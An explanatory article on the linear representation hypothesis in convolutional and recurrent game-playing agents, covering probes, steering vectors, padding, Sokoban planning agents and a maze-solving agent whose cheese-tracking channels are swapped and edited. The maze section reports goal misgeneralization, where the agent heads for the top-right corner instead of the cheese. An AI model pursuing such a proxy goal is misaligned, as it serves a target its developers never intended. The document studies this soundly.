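# Are concepts in convolutional and recurrent policy networks linear directions?

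## The linear hypothesis and how agents lay out their activations

A neural network processes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of this research on language models relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a concept, such as the gender of a noun or the sentiment of a review, as a direction in the space of its activations. Researchers have tested the hypothesis mostly on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer holds one vector of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

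Many game-playing agents process a board or an image with convolutional layers, whose activations form a grid of vectors, and some also carry memory from one move to the next. Whether these agents represent goals, objects and plans as directions depends on what "direction" means on a grid and on which of several claims a researcher is making by calling a concept linear.

### A concept as a direction

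At a given layer of a language model, each token has a vector h of d numbers. If a concept is a direction, there is a vector v of length one such that the projection of h onto v gives the strength of the concept at that token, which is how *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states the idea:

s = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), the strength is 3 + 8 = 11. Moving h at right angles to v, say to (13, 4), leaves the strength at 11, so the rest of the space can represent other concepts.

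The linear representation hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". The name caught on later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They separate a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions, and one kind of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric shells. Counterexamples like these can't refute the weak version, because its defender can always say that the features in question aren't among the linear ones.

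Lee and colleagues propose to remedy this by stating the claim for one model, one location inside it, one concept and one set of inputs. Results from a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello show why the concept must be specified. Linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white ones in its activations with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the concept was redefined as "my" discs versus "your" discs, the same kind of classifier reached 99% on the same activations.

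### Readable, steerable, used

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish measuring a concept with a linear function from changing it by adding a vector. Lee and colleagues also distinguish information that is present in a representation from information that the rest of the network uses. There are therefore three separate claims to test, that a linear function can measure a concept, that adding a vector can change it, and that the rest of the network uses it. An invented agent small enough to check by hand shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false.

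The agent must walk left or right towards a key, and one of its layers has three activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃. h₁ is 1 when the key is on the right and 0 when it is on the left, h₂ is a copy of h₁, and h₃ is always 0. The next layer computes a score r = 4h₁ + 4h₃ − 2, and the agent goes right when r is positive. The activations are (1, 1, 0) when the key is on the right, which gives r = 2, and (0, 0, 0) when it is on the left, which gives r = −2.

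A concept is *linearly decodable* if a linear probe can predict it. A probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains on recorded activations, and its output is

ẑ = w · h + b

where the weights w and the offset b come from the training. The claim is that some w and b keep the average error, over the chosen inputs, below a stated tolerance. In the toy agent the weights (0, 1, 0) with offset −0.5 give the side of the key without a single error. Yet they do so from h₂, which the next layer ignores. A perfect probe is compatible with a network that never consults what the probe has found.

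*Steering* means editing activations while the network runs, and its simplest form is addition:

h′ = h + αv

with α setting the size of the push. The claim is that behaviour then changes as the concept predicts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a stricter condition in its definition, that the push should leave the probabilities of unrelated attributes alone. In the toy agent, adding (0, 0, 1) when the key is on the left raises r from −2 to 2 and sends the agent right. But h₃ never varies in ordinary play. The push works because the next layer happens to have a weight there, and it reveals nothing about where the agent keeps track of the key.

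For the claim that the network itself *uses* a direction, the natural test is an exchange. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and moves only the component along v from one run into the other:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Copying an activation from one run into another inserts a value that the network produces by itself, so the edit stays closer to ordinary operation than an arbitrary push does. In the toy agent, copying h₁ from a run with the key on the right into one with the key on the left flips the move, while swapping h₂ or h₃ has no effect. Lee and colleagues count a representation as used only if a linear function can decode it and intervening on it produces the matching change in output.

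Real probes rarely separate the cases so neatly. A probe trained on the toy agent with an ordinary penalty on large weights would spread its weight equally over h₁ and h₂. Adding those weights to the activations would steer the agent if α were large enough, though half of the change would have no effect. Real activations also carry many concepts in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can then include other concepts that happened to occur alongside the intended one.

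Researchers commonly steer networks by adding a probe's weights to the activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, steer a puzzle-playing agent this way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why this method needs evidence beyond the probe's accuracy. Suppose someone multiplies the first of two activations by ten and divides every later weight on it by ten. The network still computes exactly what it did before. But a steering vector (1, 1) must become (10, 1) to have the same effect, while probe weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. The two vectors were identical and now point almost 80 degrees apart. If adding probe weights does steer an agent, that is therefore a separate finding about the agent.

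### Why linearity is plausible in transformers

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) attribute linear structure to the next-word training objective combined with the tendencies of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Lee and colleagues note that the proofs cover only the last layer, while in practice probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers.

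Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue from the architecture instead. They assume that each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and that the final "unembedding" matrix and the part of the attention mechanism that copies information between tokens both read this vector through linear maps. They also assume that the same parameters apply at every token position and that the scores for the next word are a linear function of the final vector.

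The proof takes a few lines. Let h(c) be the vector in context c, let W be one of the linear maps, and suppose that a fixed weighting φ of the map's outputs recovers the concept. Then

φ · W h(c) = w · h(c), where w = Wᵀφ

If two contexts express the concept to the same degree, then w · h(c₁) = w · h(c₂), so the difference between their vectors is orthogonal to w. Only the component along w affects the map's output, and w depends on the weights, so it is the same in every context. The token "France" and the phrase "the country of the Eiffel Tower" must therefore convey their shared content to the map along the same line.

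This result is weaker than it first appears, because Saurez and colleagues restrict it to "communicable" features, whose definition already includes recovery through a linear map. The theorem excludes a linear reader that finds one concept along different directions in different contexts, but it does not establish that a given concept has a linear reader. Saurez and colleagues also exempt features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the part of attention that decides which token to copy from.

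Its experiment is more relevant to game-playing agents. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear output layer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step. The MLP head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers on a circle, and there the probe also succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear head can learn a linear code but doesn't have to. The evidence comes from one small arithmetic task, but the agents studied below also end in an MLP.

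### From a board to a tensor

An agent of this kind learns by reinforcement learning. It acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to increase them. Its network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each available action, and a value, which estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A standard test is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes across a walled grid onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable.

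The agent sees the board as a stack of maps, for instance one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of maps into another. To compute output map k at column x and row y, it takes a weighted sum over a small patch of every input map:

out_k(x, y) = b_k + Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j K_kc(i, j) · in_c(x + i, y + j)

For a 3×3 patch, i and j each run over −1, 0 and 1. The block of weights K is the kernel, and the layer applies the same kernel at every location. For example, a kernel whose only non-zero weight is a 1 at i = −1 copies an input map and shifts the whole map one square to the right.

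The layer outputs an activation tensor of C×H×W numbers. Each of the C maps is a *channel*, and each of the H×W locations is a *position*, or a square when the grid matches the board. With 32 channels on a 10×10 board, the tensor has 3,200 entries. Each channel is then a map of 100 numbers, and each square has a vector of 32 numbers, one from each channel.

Before choosing an action, many agents flatten the tensor into one long list. If the list runs through channel 0 row by row, then channel 1, and so on, the entry for channel c at column x and row y is at position 100c + 10y + x. The square at column 3, row 4 of channel 0 is at position 43, the square directly below it is at 53, and the same square in channel 1 is at 143. The fully connected layer that follows has separate weights for each position. Flattening keeps all the numbers, but nothing in this layer indicates that positions 43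 and 53 are neighbouring squares, or that 43 and 143 are the same square. If the list had been shuffled the same way every time, starting before training, the layer could have learned just as well.

Flattening ties the network to one board size. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) analyses an agent whose head connects a flattened list of 3,200 activations to 256 units. The 3,200 × 256 weights (about 0.8 million) fit only a 10×10 board. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) had earlier replaced this head with a 135-parameter probe, which predicted the agent's next action 77.9% of the time and allowed the convolutional part to run on larger boards.

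### Memory on a grid

A recurrent network carries activations from one moment to the next. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, holds two vectors for this purpose, a cell state c and a hidden state h. Given a new input x, it computes three gates with values between 0 and 1, then updates both:

f = σ(W_f x + U_f h + b_f), and likewise the gates i and o with their own weights

c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ tanh(W_c x + U_c h + b_c)

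h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate f sets how much of the old cell state remains, i sets how much new content enters, and o sets how much of the result passes to the hidden state. A ConvLSTM uses the same equations, except that x, h and c are tensors and convolutions replace the matrix products. The memory then has the shape of the board, with a vector at every square.

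*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) compared an ordinary LSTM with a convolutional one on Sokoban. The ordinary LSTM compressed the encoded board into 200 numbers before storing anything. After a billion training steps, it solved 74% of test levels, while the convolutional LSTM solved 99% with slightly fewer parameters.

That convolutional version is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, and most of the work on plans inside Sokoban agents concerns the variant with three layers and three ticks. A convolutional encoder first turns the observation into a tensor. Layer 1 updates its memory from that tensor, its own previous state and the last output of layer 3. Layer 2 then updates from the encoded observation, its own state and the new output of layer 1, and layer 3 does the same with layer 2. One pass through the three layers is a tick. The agent runs three ticks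 on the same observation with the same weights, and then the flattened output of layer 3 goes to the MLP that produces policy and value. Each action therefore follows nine sequential layers of computation. With 3×3 kernels, information moves at most one square per layer, or about nine squares per action, apart from a pooling step that spreads summaries across the whole board. The memory left after the third tick carries over to the next move.

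The argument of Saurez and colleagues applies only partly to this design. Every gate begins with a convolution, which is linear, so by the same algebra each gate detects a concept through fixed weights that are the same at every square. But the gates then multiply activations together, and the final readout is an MLP. In the modular-division experiment, this kind of head let the network do without a linear code. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a DRC represents its goals and plans linearly.

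For any such experiment, a researcher must first choose which of the DRC's many activations to study. Bush and colleagues train their probes on the cell state, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues read the hidden state, and the choice matters. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues study, replacing the cell state with its average value at the first tick of every step lowered performance by about 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. Two kinds of state, three layers, three ticks and 100 squares make 1,800 vectors of 32 numbers for a single action. In a language model, a layer and a token are enough to identify the vector h that the hypothesis is about. On a board, 100 vectors remain even after the researcher has chosen a layer, a tick and a kind of state, and a plan to push a box from one corner to another may involve a dozen of them. It is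 therefore unclear whether the activation vector should be the 32 numbers at one square or all 3,200 together.

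## One square or the whole map: two units for a linear concept

A direction can be defined over one square or over the whole board. The one-square definition requires the network to represent the concept so that the same few weights can detect it wherever it occurs. A whole-board direction can use different weights for each square, which together produce a single number.

### Two definitions

Let a(x, y) be the vector of C activations at column x and row y. A *channel direction* is a vector w of C weights that gives a score at every square:

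s(x, y) = w · a(x, y)

The result is a map of H×W scores. A *whole-map direction* W has C×H×W weights, which form a separate vector W(x, y) for each square, and it gives one score for the entire tensor:

S = Σ_x Σ_y W(x, y) · a(x, y)

Any channel direction can be turned into a whole-map direction. Tiling w over the board, so that W(x, y) = w everywhere, makes S the sum of the scores s(x, y). Multiplying the tiled weights by a spatial mask m(x, y) makes S a weighted sum:

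W(x, y) = m(x, y) w gives S = Σ_x Σ_y m(x, y) s(x, y)

Tiling a channel direction w across the board and masking out all but one square gives the channel score at that square. A whole-map direction can also weight the channels differently at different squares. Its weights form a table W with a row for each square and a column for each channel, whereas tiling and masking a single w can only produce tables whose rows are all multiples of w. On an 8×8 board with 32 channels, building an arbitrary W may take up to 32 channel directions, each with its own mask.

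The two units suit different kinds of concept. Bush and colleagues point out that in most interpretability work, a concept assigns one value to each input, such as the number of empty targets on a Sokoban board. They study concepts that assign a value to each square of the board, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. A channel direction fits this second kind because it has a value at every square. A whole-map direction fits the first kind, including quantities that don't belong to any square, such as the time left in an episode.

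Work on image classifiers established the whole-map direction as a standard tool. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) find a direction for "striped" by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random ones. They call the classifier's weights a concept activation vector. If the layer is convolutional, they flatten its activations first, so the vector is a whole-map direction.

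### One object in nine places

A layer with two channels on a 3×3 board is small enough to compare the two units by hand. Suppose all 18 activations are zero until an object adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) to the two channels at its square. The dot product with the channel direction w = (0.8, 0.6) is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 at the object's square and 0 at the other eight, wherever the object is.

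Now suppose a researcher trains a whole-map probe on boards where the object is either in the top left corner or absent. The 16 activations at the other squares are zero in every example. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so those 16 weights stay at their starting value of zero. Scaled to length one, the learned direction is (0.8, 0.6) in the corner and zero elsewhere. Its score is 5 when the object is in the corner and 0 when the object is on any other square. The layer represents the object the same way at every square, but once the map is flattened into 18 numbers, the activation vectors for two different squares are orthogonal.

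Different training boards would have produced a different direction. If the object appears equally often at all nine squares, the average activation with the object minus the average without it is (4, 3)/9 at every square, which is a tiled channel direction. Summing the scores of w over the board gives 5 wherever the object is, so you can tell from the sum that an object is present but not where it is. With a mask m equal to the column number divided by 5, the score is the object's column number, 1, 2 or 3. But this only works for a single object, because two objects in columns 1 and 3 give a score of 4, and so do two objects in column 2.

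The same dependence on examples appears in trained image classifiers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a concept vector spatially dependent with respect to two locations if every image with the concept at the first location scores higher than every image with it at the second. The corner probe meets this definition, since 5 is greater than 0. Using synthetic images, they showed that examples with stripes on only one side can produce a vector for stripes on that side rather than for stripes in general. They used such vectors to test whether a classifier's response to a concept depends on where the concept is. They also list eight published papers that would have benefited from checking their concept vectors for spatial dependence.

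Steering with a whole-map direction has the same problem. Adding the corner direction to the toy layer inserts an object's activation in the corner, whatever else the board contains, so a whole-map vector taken from one board may not work on another where the object is elsewhere. With a channel direction, the researcher chooses the square and adds αw there.

### Why convolution favours a shared direction

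The convolution formula can be regrouped by offset. If K_k(i, j) is the vector of C weights that output map k applies at offset (i, j), then

out_k(x, y) = b_k + Σ_i Σ_j K_k(i, j) · a(x + i, y + j)

Each term is a channel-direction score. A 3×3 kernel has nine channel directions, one per offset, and applies the same nine at every square. In the toy layer, a kernel with (0.8, 0.6) at offset (−1, 0) and zeros elsewhere outputs 5 at the square to the right of the object.

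If the whole pattern of activations moves p columns and q rows, so that a′(x, y) = a(x − p, y − q), then substitution gives

out′_k(x, y) = out_k(x − p, y − q)

When the input to a convolution shifts, its output shifts by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance. Functions that act on each entry separately preserve this property, and so do the gates of a ConvLSTM, which multiply entries at the same square.

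Representing a concept with the same direction at every square suits convolution, which applies the same weights at every square. Suppose a layer represented a box with its first channel on the left half of the board and its second channel on the right half. A later kernel that detects boxes would have to weight both channels everywhere, so on the left half it would also respond to whatever the second channel represents there. Avoiding this would require different weights on each half, which convolution doesn't allow.

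This is a reason to expect channel directions, but it doesn't prove that a network has them. A network can spread a concept over several neighbouring squares, or represent it at each square in a way that no linear function can decode. The argument also assumes that the board has no edges.

### Where translation symmetry fails

At the edge of the board, a kernel extends over squares that don't exist, and most networks fill these with zeros. This zero padding makes the edge detectable. For example, the toy kernel that copies the object's score one square to the right loses the score of an object in the right-hand column, because the copy would fall outside the board. Summing the output map then gives 5 for an object in either of the first two columns and 0 for one in the third, even though the kernel and the sum treat every square alike.

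A network can learn this trick. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network to decide whether a patch lay at the top left or the bottom right of an image. The network had a single 5×5 kernel, followed by the maximum over the whole image. It classified the patch perfectly, even though the patch was identical in both places. Their explanation starts from how often a convolution uses each input. For a kernel of width 2k + 1 with zero padding, an input in column a ≤ k contributes to a + k output columns, while an input far from the edge contributes to 2k + 1. A 3×3 kernel therefore uses a corner square four times, any other edge square six times and an interior square nine times.

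The effect can reach far into an image. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in one of two corners of a black square and surrounded the square with a growing black border. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, could still distinguish the corners when the border was 128 pixels wide. In the 224-pixel images such classifiers usually process, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge. A network whose units each covered only 33×33 pixels failed when the photographs were far from the edge. Distances on an 8×8 board are much smaller, so with 3×3 kernels, padding can influence every square after four of the nine layers a DRC applies before each action.

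In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) measured how much information about position the activations contain. They froze a trained image classifier, VGG16, and trained one 3×3 convolution without padding to predict the same map for every image, with values rising from left to right. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the correct map, compared with 0.01 when the convolution received only the image. Features from the first block of VGG16 gave 0.10 and those from the fifth gave 0.66, so deeper layers carried more information about position.

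When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell to 0.38. Removing padding from a network trained with it may also damage other features. A second experiment avoids this problem by training small classifiers from the start with different kinds of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with values wrapped around from the opposite side, and 0.20 with no padding. Zero padding is therefore a major source of position information in these networks, though probably not the only one.

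The two groups appear to disagree about convolution without padding because they measure different things. Kayhan and van Gemert rank it as the *most* open to exploiting location. Without padding, a kernel uses inputs near the edge even less often than it does with padding, so a network can treat an object there differently from the same object in the middle. Islam and colleagues test whether activations reveal their position regardless of what the image shows, and without padding there are no artificial zeros to mark the edge.

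Sokoban agents have further sources of position information. Guez and colleagues give their convolutions an extra input map, with ones on the boundary and zeros inside, so that the network can detect the edge. Their pooling step preserves the symmetry, since it takes the mean and maximum of each channel, mixes them linearly and copies the result to every square. The pooling step in Bush and colleagues' agent instead has separate weights for each square. It maps 64 pooled numbers to 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 outputs, which takes 131,072 weights in each layer. It also adds 2,048 learned offsets, so each square receives its own fixed vector at every tick. This design does not force a concept to have the same direction at every square, so if a shared channel direction works in that agent, its success is evidence about what the network learned.

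Edges also complicate the analysis of weights. Taufeeque and colleagues study an encoder that applies two 4×4 convolutions with no nonlinear step between them. They merge these convolutions with a gate's 3×3 kernel into a single 9×9 kernel that shows how the gate responds to the observation. The merged kernel is exact only away from the edge, because near the edge each convolution discards the values that fall outside the board and the next one uses zeros in their place.

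The symmetry ends by design at the flattened head, where each unit in the first fully connected layer computes a whole-map score. An agent's convolutional layers therefore read channel directions, while its head reads whole-map directions. In the agent of Taufeeque and colleagues, pooling copies the next action to all squares before the head reads it, so even a tiled direction could detect it at the head.

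### A coincidence that no whole-map direction can detect

Whole-map directions include tiled and masked channel directions, but they cannot read everything a channel direction can when the question is whether something happens *somewhere* on the board.

Let one map mark the square of object A with a 1 and have zeros elsewhere, and let a second map do the same for object B. If A is at square p and B at square q, a whole-map direction gives the score u_p + v_q, where u holds its weights on the first map and v its weights on the second. A linear classifier adds an offset b and answers "same square" when the total is positive. For any two squares 1 and 2, it must satisfy

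(1,1): u₁ + v₁ + b > 0

(2,2): u₂ + v₂ + b > 0

(1,2): u₁ + v₂ + b ≤ 0

(2,1): u₂ + v₁ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first two lines gives u₁ + u₂ + v₁ + v₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the last two gives u₁ + u₂ + v₁ + v₂ + 2b ≤ 0. They can't both be true, so no choice of weights works, and more training data wouldn't help. If the four cases are equally common, a linear classifier can get at most 75% of them right.

At a single square, the channel direction (1, 1) scores 2 if the objects coincide there and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 finds the shared square. A convolutional layer can compute the same score, subtract 1 and replace negative values with zero. The resulting channel has a 1 at the shared square and zeros elsewhere, so its sum shows whether the objects coincide anywhere on the map. A concept can therefore be impossible to read with a whole-map direction at one layer and easy to read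 with one at the next.

In Sokoban, "some box is on a target" has this form if boxes and targets occupy separate maps. Bush and colleagues give their agent seven maps, one of which marks boxes already on targets, so a tiled direction can count those boxes directly from the observation.

Some relations between two objects don't cause this difficulty. A whole-map direction can test whether A is to the left of B by weighting each square in A's map by minus its column number and each square in B's map by its column number. The score is B's column minus A's column, which is positive exactly when A is further left. A channel direction can't make this comparison unless earlier layers have brought information about both objects to one square.

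### What each probe has to learn

The choice of unit also determines how many weights a probe has. In Bush and colleagues' agent, each layer's cell state has 8×8×32 activations, and their probes distinguish five classes: the four directions and "never". The weight counts, excluding offsets, are as follows.

| Probe | Activations used per answer | Answers per board | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1, shared by all squares | 32 | 64 | 160 |
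| 3×3, shared by all squares | 288 | 64 | 1,440 |
| Separate 1×1 probe for each square | 32 | 64 | 10,240 |
| One whole-map probe | 2,048 | 1 | 10,240 |
| Separate whole-map probe for each square | 2,048 | 64 | 655,360 |

The smallest probe also gets the most data per weight. Bush and colleagues train on about 106,600 transitions, each with 64 labelled squares, so a shared 1×1 probe has about 6.8 million examples for 160 weights, though neighbouring squares and successive moves are far from independent. In the last row of the table, each square's own probe has 10,240 weights and only the 106,600 boards to train on. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also treats each square as a separate data point, on 10×10 boards, while its global probes take 6,400 inputs per layer.

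A large probe may also compute the concept itself from other information on the board. To check, Bush and colleagues train probes of the same shape on the raw observation. If a larger patch helps the observation probe much more than the cell-state probe, the agent has probably already gathered the relevant information at the square.

Larger probes also need padding near the edge of the board, which a 1×1 probe does not. A 3×3 probe on an edge square extends beyond the board, and the 7×7 probes that Bush and colleagues also try fit entirely inside an 8×8 board only when centered on one of four squares. If the padding is zeros, it can reveal position. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports this effect in a readout applied directly to images. In later experiments by Islam and colleagues, one ring of zeros around the image raised the correlation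 from 0.01 to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40.

Sharing weights also has a drawback. Bush and colleagues implement their probes as convolutions, so each probe must use the same direction at every square. If the agent used one direction near the edge and another in the middle, the probe would be less accurate, and we couldn't tell why from its score alone. Separate 1×1 probes for each square could detect the difference, but they would need 64 times as many weights, and each probe would get only one example per board.

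A whole-map probe can fail for the opposite reason. Bush and colleagues trained global probes, with 10,240 weights each, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. They did only modestly better than probes on the raw observation. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't linearly represent a list of future actions, and note that a linear probe usually can't tell which of several planned paths the agent will follow first. The proof above suggests a further obstacle even with only one path. Suppose one map marks the agent's square and another marks the squares where the plan is to move left. The next move is left exactly when the agent's square is marked on both maps, and no whole-map direction can detect that from those two maps.

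## Goal location as an activation map in a maze-solving agent

Researchers have looked for channel directions in a trained agent, a mouse that crosses a maze to reach a piece of cheese. The task is simple enough to check by eye. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, to study how agents come to pursue the wrong goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then examined its activations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

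### An agent trained with the cheese in one corner

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The agent sees the whole maze as a 64×64 colour image and can move in four directions or stay where it is. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks on this task, placing the cheese only in the top-right n×n squares when training network n. Mini and colleagues mainly study network 5, which was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

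This network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. The layers form three blocks of five. Each block begins with a convolution and a pooling step that halves the grid's width and height. Each block then has two residual blocks, each of which adds the output of two convolutions to its input. The network flattens the last tensor and passes it to fully connected layers, as the Sokoban agents do.

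When the cheese lies outside the top-right 5×5 region, the agent sometimes walks past the turn toward it and heads for the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Bumping into walls would instead be a failure of capability.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path that the agent takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of τ if the agent is pursuing some reward function, averaged over possible reward functions. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability under an arbitrary policy, averaged over possible policies. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

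p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only in a small gridworld. For the mazes, they inferred the goal from where the agent went.

The fifth network was trained on mazes where the cheese could be on any free square of a 5×5 region. Going to the corner was therefore not enough to earn the reward, and the network had to learn something about the cheese as well. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that agents trained this way still used location as a proxy, and continued to do so until the region was quite large.

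The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner often start out the same, then separate at a square called the *decision square*. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the 5×5 region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, and distances in the maze partly predict when it doesn't.

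### Eleven maps of the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for a representation of the cheese's location in a layer about halfway through the network, after the eighth convolution. Its activation tensor has 128 channels on a 16×16 grid, or 32,768 numbers. They plotted channels as heat maps while moving the cheese around a maze. Channel 55 had a patch of positive values where the cheese was, and the patch moved with the cheese. They checked all the channels and found eleven that behaved this way.

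Each of these is a channel direction of the simplest kind. The weight vector has a 1 for channel 55 and a 0 for the other 127 channels, so the score at each position is just the activation:

s(x, y) = a₅₅(x, y)

The channel determines the concept, "cheese", and the position of the high score gives its value, the cheese's location. The size of the score indicates little more than whether cheese is there, unlike the size of a projection in a language model. Finding the cheese's coordinates requires an operation on the whole map, such as locating its maximum.

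Much of this layout follows from the architecture. At this depth, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 positions in a channel, because eight small convolutions spread information no further. A channel that responds to the cheese can therefore respond to it only at nearby positions. Training made particular channels respond to cheese and to relatively little else. The maps are also coarse. A 25×25 maze is mapped onto a 16×16 grid, so each position covers about one and a half maze squares in width and height.

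A person can read the location of the cheese from the heat maps of these channels, but this doesn't establish that the later layers use these channels to locate it.

### Swapping maps between mazes

To test whether the network uses the maps, Mini and colleagues applied the exchange test for causal use to all eleven whole maps at once. They ran the network on maze B, saved the activations of the eleven channels, and inserted them while the network processed maze A. The other 117 channels kept their values from maze A. If the eleven channels carry only the location of the cheese, maps from a maze with different walls but the same cheese location should leave behaviour unchanged, while maps from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent.

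Across 200 mazes, inserting maps with a different cheese location changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for maps with the same cheese location. This gap is good evidence that the later layers use the location. The channels also carry something besides the location, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge, because maps with the same location still changed the action in some cases.

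A perfect representation of the cheese wouldn't have produced 100% in the first condition either. Some of the new locations are down the same branch of the maze as the old one, and in other mazes the agent heads for the corner anyway. The 117 untouched channels may also still indicate where the cheese actually is.

When the inserted maps placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right instead. It often ignores real cheese that far away too. The maps therefore seem to supply a location that later layers may or may not use. "Where the cheese is" fits this evidence better than "where the agent intends to go", although Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. Someone monitoring channel 55 would see the cheese marked whether or not the agent goes to it.

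### Moving the target with one number

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent by hand. They chose a place in the maze, found the corresponding position on the 16×16 grid, and set channel 55 to +5.5 there at every step. This changed one activation out of 32,768. The agent often walked towards the chosen place and ignored the cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the maze and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to a target square. If the direct path to square s_t takes t steps, with action a_i in state s_i, the normalized path probability is

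P(s_t) = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. A path of any length scores 0.8 if the agent takes each correct step with probability 0.8, so near and distant squares are comparable.

On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 of following the path to the target, taken over all reachable squares. Setting all eleven channels to +1.0 at the target position raised it to 0.695. This difference compounds along a path. Over ten steps, the agent would reach the target without a pause or detour 1.3% of the time at 0.647 per step, and 2.6% of the time at 0.695. The eleven-channel edit is also the smaller vector, with eleven entries of 1.0 and a length of 3.3.

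The measure is weak in mazes because most steps run along corridors and only a few involve a choice. If a path has twenty corridor steps, each with probability 0.95, and one fork where the agent turns the right way with probability 0.05, the path scores 0.83 even though the agent almost always misses the turn. We therefore can't tell from an average of 0.695 how often the edits changed the agent's choice at forks.

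Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese outside the eleven channels. They are probably right, though the form of the edit may also contribute to the difference. Channel 55 is usually around 0.6 at the cheese, so +5.5 is about nine times its usual value. Real cheese also produces a patch of activity across many channels, whereas this edit produces a single spike. The swap has neither problem, so it is better evidence of what the network normally does, though the spike is more convenient for steering.

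Squares farther from the path between the agent's starting square and the top-right corner were much harder to target. Even so, when the edit used seven of the channels, targeting a square made the agent more likely to reach it at every distance from that path. As with the swapped maps, the agent's attraction to the corner worked against the edit.

### Does it matter that people picked the channels by eye?

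Mini and colleagues had no numerical criterion for deciding which channels track the cheese. People tend to notice channels with large, clean patches, and these may affect behaviour more than most channels do, regardless of what they represent. In a relevant control experiment on 30 mazes, they replaced either the eleven chosen channels or eleven others picked at random, and measured the average change in action probabilities over all free squares.

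| Channels replaced | Maps with the same cheese location | Maps with a random cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 channels picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The worry about selection is partly justified. Replacing the chosen channels had a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese location stayed the same, and Mini and colleagues suggest that their selection may have favoured influential channels. But selection for influence alone would raise both numbers in the first row, so it wouldn't explain why changing the cheese location adds 0.38 percentage points for the chosen channels and nothing for the random ones. The totals are small partly because they average over squares where the agent has no real choice.

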